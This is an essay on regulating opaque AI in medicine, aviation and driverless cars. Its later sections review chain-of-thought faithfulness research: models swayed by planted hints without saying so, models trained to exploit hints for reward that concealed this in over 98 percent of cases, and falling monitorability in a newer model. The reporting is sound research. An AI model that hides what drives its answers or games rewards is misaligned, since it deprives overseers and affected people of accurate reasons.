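It is easier to infer a person's competence from an exam than a model's. A doctor who can answer hard questions about drug interactions can almost certainly read a date correctly too, and examiners take this for granted. A language model can do well on the hard questions and still fail at something no examiner would think to check. It may also have seen the questions during training, a problem the FDA acknowledges for public tests.

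Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA's proposal does not discuss how developers should define what the product has to do, although any pass mark depends on that definition. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The trade would speed up access, but some patients would be exposed to errors that a longer study would have found.

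The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals argue that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools because they are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The law firm Covington thinks a formal policy may be months or years away (Covington, 2026, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

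Utah is already trying a form of supervised practice. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Becker's Hospital Review* in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

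If the physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 3 percent. After 500 cases without a serious mistake, the figure falls to about 0.6 percent. That may be good enough for acne creams, where a mistake will usually do little damage, but not for a drug that can kill. The calculation also assumes that physicians notice the mistakes, and some, such as a missed allergy, may become apparent only after the patient has used the cream.

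### The case that reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London defends this reliance on testing in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that doctors have never had to know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers discovered its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody is sure how it stabilises mood. Doctors are justified in prescribing these drugs because they have evidence that patients who take them do better.

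London also thinks that demanding explanations can do harm. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and doctors have persisted with ineffective treatments because the theory behind them sounded convincing. For decades surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they misunderstood how the disease spreads. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its reasoning is easier to follow, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate model would have avoided.

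Zerilli and colleagues' charge of a double standard applies to medicine too. A radiologist who sees a tumour cannot describe the brain processes that led them to see it, and the reasons people give for their decisions are sometimes rationalisations. We do not ask doctors to explain what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think we should ask of machines only the kind of explanation we ask of people, which refers to evidence and goals rather than mechanism.

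The comparison with doctors is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban opaque models altogether, but it has limits. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion often catches them, whereas every hospital that uses the same model gets the same mistake. A colleague can also ask a doctor follow-up questions, and a licensing board can hold the doctor responsible for the answers.

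The comparison with drugs implies a higher standard of testing than most AI devices have met. Doctors can trust lithium without understanding how it works because researchers have compared patients who took it with similar patients who did not. Very few public summaries of AI devices report a randomised trial. A model's accuracy can also change with the scanner, the patients and the way staff record information, whereas a pill is the same in every hospital. London insists that developers verify a model's accuracy for each proposed use, so the shortfall in testing is a criticism of current practice more than of his argument.

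### Models that scored well for the wrong reasons

A harder objection is that a model can pass its tests by exploiting something unrelated to disease. Zech and colleagues describe an example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new X-rays from the same institutions and from elsewhere.

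About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the NIH. A network could therefore do well just by recognising where an X-ray came from. To see how well, suppose it gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Mount Sinai supplied about 92 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia but only about 20 percent of those without, so

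AUC ≈ 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

A rule that ignores the patient's lungs had an AUC of 0.86, which looks respectable given that guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Zech and colleagues showed that networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers staff use to label left and right. A network trained on X-rays from two institutions had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same institutions but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

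Researchers caught this error only because they tested the model on X-rays from a hospital that had contributed no training data. A regulator could require the same test for every X-ray model without asking how the model reaches its answers.

The same test is less dependable when hospitals share the misleading cue. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied models that detect Covid-19 from X-rays. Developers had often taken their Covid-19 X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another. The resulting models relied on cues such as text on the image and the patient's position, and their accuracy fell sharply on X-rays from new hospitals. But DeGrave and colleagues also showed that a shortcut can still work at a new hospital. For example, if most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model that recognises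 bedside X-rays will look accurate at most hospitals but may miss the disease in patients well enough to stand.

DeGrave and colleagues found the cues with methods that highlight or alter the parts of an image that affect a model's output, and concluded that such explanations should be required before clinical use. Testers could catch the bedside shortcut without these methods by measuring accuracy separately for patients in bed and patients standing up, but only if they already suspected it. An explanation method can suggest what to test. It is less certain that explanations also help doctors at work, because experiments on clinicians who saw them had mixed results.

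*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an error that testing at other hospitals might never reveal. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model trained on the same data, whose rules anyone could read, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same thing.

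Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often in the data, because hospitals knew they were at high risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of other pneumonia patients die, and that people with asthma die 20 percent of the time with ordinary care but 5 percent of the time with intensive care. If nearly all of them get intensive care, the records will show a death rate of about 5 percent, half that of other patients. If a model learns this pattern and recommends sending people with asthma home, they lose the care that kept their death rate low.

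Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals, or from any other hospital that gave people with asthma the same special care, would only have confirmed its predictions. The FDA's shadow deployment would not have revealed the error either, because staff would have kept treating patients as before. A trial in which staff followed the model's advice on whom to send home could have revealed it, but only by putting people with asthma in danger.

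Someone could have tested the model more safely, without access to its weights, by adding asthma to a patient's record, changing nothing else, and watching the predicted risk fall. The model had only 46 inputs, so a tester could have tried this with each of them in an afternoon and shown the results to a doctor, who would have spotted the problem. X-rays and chatbot conversations have no such list of meaningful inputs, so testers have to guess which features might matter.

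Caruana and colleagues preferred a model that shows the effect of each input as a graph, and it was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It too had learned that asthma was protective, but doctors could see this and correct it. London could reply that nobody had validated the neural network for the decision it was supposed to inform. The network accurately predicted who would die under the care hospitals were already giving, but hospitals needed to know who would die if sent home.

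## Certifying AI in aircraft and cars

Aviation is the strongest case for the claim that opacity keeps AI out of safety-critical work. Medical regulators approve opaque models largely on test results, but aviation authorities have long refused to rely on testing alone for critical software, even software that people wrote and can read. They also want evidence of how the developers built it, and much of that evidence does not exist for a neural network.

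### Tracing every line of code to a requirement

Developers of aircraft software in the United States and Europe follow a standard called DO-178C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that such standards assume engineers can specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace it and test it. The rules are strictest for Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, and get looser down to Level D, whose failure would be a minor problem. Take a Level A program that sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up:

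1. Engineers write the requirement, for example "sound the warning below 500 feet if the landing gear is up".
2. They break it into more detailed requirements, write the code, and record which lines implement which requirement. Every requirement must lead to some code, and every line of code must lead back to a requirement.
3. They write tests from the requirements and run them.
4. They measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here: low with the gear up (warning), high with the gear up (no warning), and low with the gear down (no warning).

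The last step helps engineers find behaviour that nobody asked for. If a line of code never runs while they test every requirement, then a requirement or a test is missing, or the line should not be there.

Neither tracing requirements to code nor measuring test coverage works for a neural network. Its code is short and repetitive, and its behaviour depends on the weights. Engineers can write the requirement "recognise a runway", but they cannot say which weights implement it or whether some of those weights also do something else. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace (2023) concludes that neither the weights nor the lines of code are design choices traceable to a specific requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

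*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) adds that AI systems may give different outputs for the same input, so engineers cannot verify them by repeating a test. This is true of chatbots that choose their words partly at random, but need not be true of a network in an aircraft. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace describes freezing a network after training so that the same input always gives the same output. Freezing makes tests repeatable but does not restore the missing trace.

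### What Europe proposes instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to replace the trace with evidence about the data and the training. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA calls this "learning assurance". For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility.
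2. It shows that its images cover those conditions without important gaps, checks the labels, and sets aside independent images for testing.
3. It trains the network and keeps enough records to trace the finished version back to its data and training runs.
4. It estimates how much worse the network could perform on new images, and tests whether small changes to an image, such as noise, upset the result.
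5. It installs the frozen network on the aircraft's computer and shows that the move has not degraded its behaviour.
6. It records data in service, so that engineers can monitor safety and investigators can study accidents.

EASA also asks for explanations, and it distinguishes those that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots need. An engineer may want to know which parts of an image drive the output, while a pilot needs something short enough to use during a landing. EASA's guidance does not require a full explanation of the network for approval. The agency accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and in that case it expects other measures to deal with the remaining risk.

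The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules will take more time. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

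### Which uses regulators accept

For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in Level A or B software, where a failure could destroy an aircraft or seriously injure people. It will consider Level C and D software if the network learned from labelled examples (supervised learning), but only Level D if the examples had no labels. EASA says this is because it has little experience of such systems in service, and because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest requirements for critical software.

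An industry standard that would fill part of this gap is late. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been writing ED-324 or ARP6983, a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments on an early draft and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only supervised networks that do not change in service, and nothing above Level C. The 2025 draft goes one level further than EASA's concept paper for air traffic control systems, so the two may conflict on those systems.

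The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. Its clearest precedent is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the rules. This agreement is not an approval to install the network in an aircraft. The function is rated Level D because the pilot can ignore a poor suggestion.

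Ford uses this project to argue that regulators should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. The argument works well for cruising altitudes because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can presumably run on as many flights as they like to check the network's answers. No such algorithm exists for recognising an obstacle on a runway, so people have to label the images, and some scenes will always be missing.

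The FAA has its own doubts about the draft standard, which it thinks focuses too much on how developers build a network and not enough on evaluating the finished one. It wants better tests, with developers setting and meeting requirements for properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, but it isn't asking them to explain the network's reasoning.

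More ambitious uses are at an earlier stage. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun warnings and the detection of other aircraft as likely early approvals in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approval by the end of 2025, but EASA (2026) mentioned none when it summarised its AI work for a conference of aviation authorities in September. EASA's 2024 concept paper left reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, for a later update. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, which is a first step towards rules for such systems but does not allow their use.

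### How much testing would be enough

Could a developer make up for the missing trace by testing a network for long enough? Suppose it fails on any one trial with probability p. It will pass n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs enough successful trials to bring that probability down to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

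For large passenger aircraft, regulators set a maximum rate for each severity of failure. The formula turns those rates into hours of testing:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | EASA accepts machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | No |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | No |
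| C | Much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Supervised only |
| D | Minor inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes |

One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to reach three billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach the Level C figure in one year and the Level B figure in a century. Testing stops being practical beyond about Level C, which is also where EASA stops, though EASA does not give this as its reason. A single failure would raise every figure in the fourth column by more than half, and a change to the network could mean restarting the tests.

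Butler and Finelli made the same argument about conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their argument helps explain why certification under DO-178C relies on requirements, traces and reviews instead of a measured failure rate. Developers lose much of that evidence with a neural network, and testing cannot replace it for the most critical functions.

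A possible way round this is to surround the network with simpler safeguards. In Evans's account, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation describes an aircraft that detects a failing model, alerts the pilot and switches to a safe mode. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and a conventional monitor misses one such error in 10,000. Together they would fail once in a billion hours, but the network would need no more than a few hundred thousand hours of testing.

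The multiplication is valid only if the monitor works at least as well as usual when the network fails. This condition might not hold in fog, for example, which could make both fail. EASA is cautious about such arguments and, at least until EASA has more experience, does not let developers lower the assurance level of any item within an AI component.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Driverless cars have advanced much further than AI in aircraft, although they too depend on neural networks. One reason is that no US federal agency approves a car's driving software before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and states such as California issue permits for driverless operation. Another reason is that driverless cars have to be safer than human drivers, who crash far more often than airliners do.

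In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safer than human drivers. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were actually 20 percent safer than human drivers, demonstrating it would take about 11 billion miles, because some deaths would occur and two similar rates would have to be told apart statistically.

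Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven about the first of those distances. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (*Fortune*, November 2026).

This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to measure. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had 180. Chance would typically shift Waymo's count by about 13 (the square root of 180), so the true reduction would probably lie between 79 and 85 percent. Errors in the comparison are a bigger worry than chance. Waymo chose the method, and the result depends on how well the method matched human drivers to the streets Waymo's cars use and allowed for minor crashes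 that people never report.

The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. The 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Whether a death counts can also be debatable. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The human rate of 1.09 includes deaths in crashes of every kind, so a fair comparison should also include deaths caused by other drivers.

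A total also combines many versions of the software. Using the same invented figures, suppose Waymo released an update that was no safer than a human driver, and its cars drove the last 5 million miles with it. They would have about 18 injury crashes in those miles instead of 3, yet the overall reduction would only fall from 82 to about 80 percent. Publishing separate figures for each version would reveal the change. But each new version would then start with very few miles, and Waymo would have to argue that it was similar enough to earlier versions for their record to count. Simulations and repeated tests can support that argument, but nobody can settle it by comparing the old and new weights.

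On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

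The two kinds of evidence are consistent, because cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still behave badly in rare situations. Since nobody was hurt, the incident would not be counted as an injury crash, even though driving into a closed road could kill a worker. Cars in a fleet also make the same mistakes, as do hospitals that use the same model, and several Waymos made this one.

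An explanation of the network might have revealed this weakness in advance. A track test with cones and a parked patrol car might have revealed it too. Such a test is cheaper and already possible, but testers have to anticipate the situation. California's response was proportionate to what was known, since it removed the cars from the roads where the problem had appeared and left them where their record was good. Opacity has not kept AI out of driving, but regulators have had to discover some of the AI's limits after the cars were in service.

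### Proving that a network obeys a rule

Mathematical proof, or formal verification, can cover every input in a given range, including ones that no tester would think of. It uses the network's weights, but nobody has to know what the weights mean.

A network with two neurons shows how. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and the rule is that its output y must never exceed 1:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)  h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)  y = h₁ + h₂

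Testing a million values of x would leave infinitely many untested, so a verifier works out the range of each neuron instead. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, which proves only that y is at most 2. The verifier then considers two cases. If x is 0.5 or less, h₁ is 0, so y equals h₂. If x is 0.5 or more, h₂ is 0, so y equals h₁. In both cases y is at most 1, so the rule holds for every input.

Checking every case is difficult because each neuron of this kind is either off, with an output of 0, or on, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a way to avoid examining most of them. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and used five numbers, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, to choose between five instructions, such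 as "strong left". The researchers proved, for example, that most of the networks would never report that all was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. For some other rules, the program ran out of time or found a situation in which a network broke the rule. A developer could use such a counterexample to correct the network before it was used in flight.

Newer tools can handle much larger networks. By 2022 the annual competition for verification software included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The largest open Qwen model has about 17,000 times as many. For VGG16, the tools had to prove only that slight changes to a particular image would not alter the network's answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the techniques that EASA is exploring as evidence for certification. They also warn that a network can behave slightly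 differently on an aircraft's computer than on the machine it was trained on, so a proof would have to cover the version running on the aircraft.

Faster verification tools would still need a rule to prove. For collision avoidance, engineers can write one in terms of distances, angles and speeds. For a camera, they would have to define a pedestrian or a runway as a condition on millions of pixel values. Nobody knows how to do that, which is why they train a network instead. A verifier can prove that slight noise will not change the network's answer of "runway", but this does not prove that the picture shows a runway rather than a motorway.

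## Whether explanations are accurate and help people catch errors

US lenders must tell borrowers why they were refused, the FDA exempts some software if doctors can review the basis for its advice, and EASA wants explanations for pilots and engineers. These rules make sense only if the explanations accurately describe the model, and some also depend on people using the explanations to notice mistakes. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that neither holds reliably for opaque models.

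### Heatmaps that hardly change when the model is destroyed

An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the output. Nobody can check this directly for an opaque model, because that would require already knowing the cause. Researchers instead change something that a faithful explanation would have to reflect and see whether the explanation changes too.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's output. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the model's score S (for "bird", say) changes as pixel x gets brighter. The researchers tested this method and several more elaborate ones in three steps:

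1. They took a trained image classifier and made a heatmap for a picture.
2. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until nothing it had learned was left.
3. They made the heatmap again at each stage and measured how similar it was to the original.

Researchers tested heatmap explanations by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so if its heatmap looks the same as before, the heatmap was never showing what the network had learned. The plain gradient and a method called Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, producing almost the same heatmap however much of the network the researchers had randomised.

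The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. If someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and trained a new network on them, an explanation that stayed the same could not reflect the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

The failed methods had seemed convincing because their heatmaps traced the outline of the object. A simple edge detector, which has no access to the model at all, produced strikingly similar pictures. Some other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and a row of four invented pixels shows how this can mislead the eye:

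| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Product, trained network | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Product, random network | 0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

Both products are nonzero only at the two bright pixels, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The sign at pixel 2 has flipped, so comparing the numbers would reveal the difference, but a person looking at the picture sees the same shape.

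A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), counters that whether a method passes depends on the images used. It tested methods on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good heatmap had to highlight that one. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. In general, though, nobody knows what the correct heatmap would look like. A hospital could not rely on a published list of good and bad methods, and would need someone to repeat the tests on its own model and kind of scan.

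### Planting a hint in the question

A language model can give its explanation in words. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting something that they know will influence the answer. The largest such test on open models is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, and works like this:

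1. Ask the model a multiple-choice exam question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have another model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model switches 200 answers and mentions the hint in 50 of them, the rate is 25 percent.

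Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, and found that suggested answers could sway models without ever appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. Young reports their results and adds 12 open models, which switched 10,276 answers between them. Some of the rates are:

| Model | Tested by | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
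| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 90% |
| QwQ-32B | Young | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 40% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice with very different results. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the tests. The judging method also affects the results. One method gave an average of 70 percent across the 12 models, and another gave 83 percent for the same answers. None of these figures is a fixed property of a model, and figures from different studies aren't comparable.

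The type of hint also made a large difference. The models' reasoning acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key in 79 percent of cases, the professor's opinion in 54 percent, and a claim that the model had given the same answer before in 36 percent. The influences that models mention least are probably common in ordinary use. A doctor who types "I suspect pneumonia" before asking for a diagnosis has unintentionally given the model such a hint.

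Users often see less than the researchers did. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 88 percent of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, but only about 29 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A rejected loan applicant who asked such a model for its reasons would normally see only the final answer, which is more likely than the reasoning to omit what influenced the decision.

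This test covers only the one influence that the researchers planted, so a high score does not show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. The test could also be too artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looks for contradictions instead of planting hints. For example, one could ask a model whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and, separately, whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. If it answers yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, something other than those arguments is probably determining its answers. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

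### Whether written reasoning is becoming more faithful

Young's results give some reason for optimism. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than its predecessor, QwQ-32B. Model size made little difference. But two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend, and training can also have the opposite effect. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

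The best evidence on a more recent and stronger model is discouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another AI model, can detect a behaviour such as cheating on a task from what it is allowed to see. It differs from faithfulness, so Astra's result does not contradict Young's. By one test, written reasoning has become more faithful in two families of open models, but it has become less useful for oversight in one of the most capable models.

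OpenAI thinks monitorability is the property to aim for. On its alignment research blog, it argues that faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure. For instance, reasoning that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 leaves out part of the model's computation, but any monitor that can do the arithmetic can still follow it. *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly argues that establishing faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes. OpenAI's researchers also report, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone.

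This is a good argument for a company that wants to catch misbehaviour, since the reasoning only needs to contain enough clues. It doesn't help someone who is legally entitled to the true reasons for a decision, such as a borrower who was refused a loan, because the chain of thought could contain enough clues to reveal misbehaviour and still omit the factor that led to the refusal.

Access to the reasoning also does not guarantee that a monitor will judge it correctly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three open models analyse computer code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models, all older than Astra, graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury could see the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by one of the models,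 the jury's grades matched the human ones 42 percent of the time, less than the 53 percent it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one analysis in which hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a piece of text and then overflow it. But the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the first null character, so the overflow could not happen as described. When Li and colleagues tried a stricter marking scheme, the jury accepted almost nothing. The task was hard but feasible, since two human experts agreed with each other considerably better than the jury agreed with either of them.

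### What happens when people see explanations

Many experiments on people measure whether they like or trust an explanation. A better test is to give people a model that is sometimes wrong and see whether its explanations help them notice the errors.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model's errors, as Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to predict pneumonia whenever the patient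 was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays as explanations.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 points from a baseline of 73 percent. The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped modestly, but they did not fully protect the clinicians.

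The heatmaps were apparently accurate but hard to interpret. Some highlighted irrelevant features, such as older patients' low bone density, which was a clue that the model was using age. The clinicians would have had to recognise why a model that diagnoses lung disease was highlighting bone. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence such as "this model predicts pneumonia in anyone over 80" might have worked better, but someone would have to discover the bias before writing it.

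A smaller experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also found little benefit from explanations. Each surgeon read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on medical images is limited either way.

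*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with the inherently interpretable models that Rudin recommends, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. Some could see how much the formula added for each bathroom and square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

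People who saw a formula with just two factors were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. They were no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, although following it would have improved their estimates. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula's price was much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see how the formula reached this price stayed closer to it than people who could not.

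The likely cause is information overload, since people busy reading the formula may not have noticed how unusual the apartment was. Two variations of the experiment support this. Participants who saw the formula got better at correcting the model's mistakes when they made their own estimate before seeing the model, and their disadvantage essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Warning people that a case is unlike the ones a model learned from may therefore help more than explaining how the model works, and this is possible even for an opaque model.

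The participants were laypeople paid a few dollars, not loan officers or doctors with time to study a model. Doctors could see the mistake about asthma in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model because it was readable, but they were examining the model itself, with no patient waiting.

A bad explanation can also help people catch errors, by prompting them to think again if they can tell that it is bad. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of how laypeople understand radiology reports, found cases in which both the person and the AI were wrong at first, and seeing the AI's explanation led the person to the right answer.

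### Explanations across hundreds of experiments

A single experiment can mislead, so it is worth looking at the averages. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and people working with AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is essentially

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

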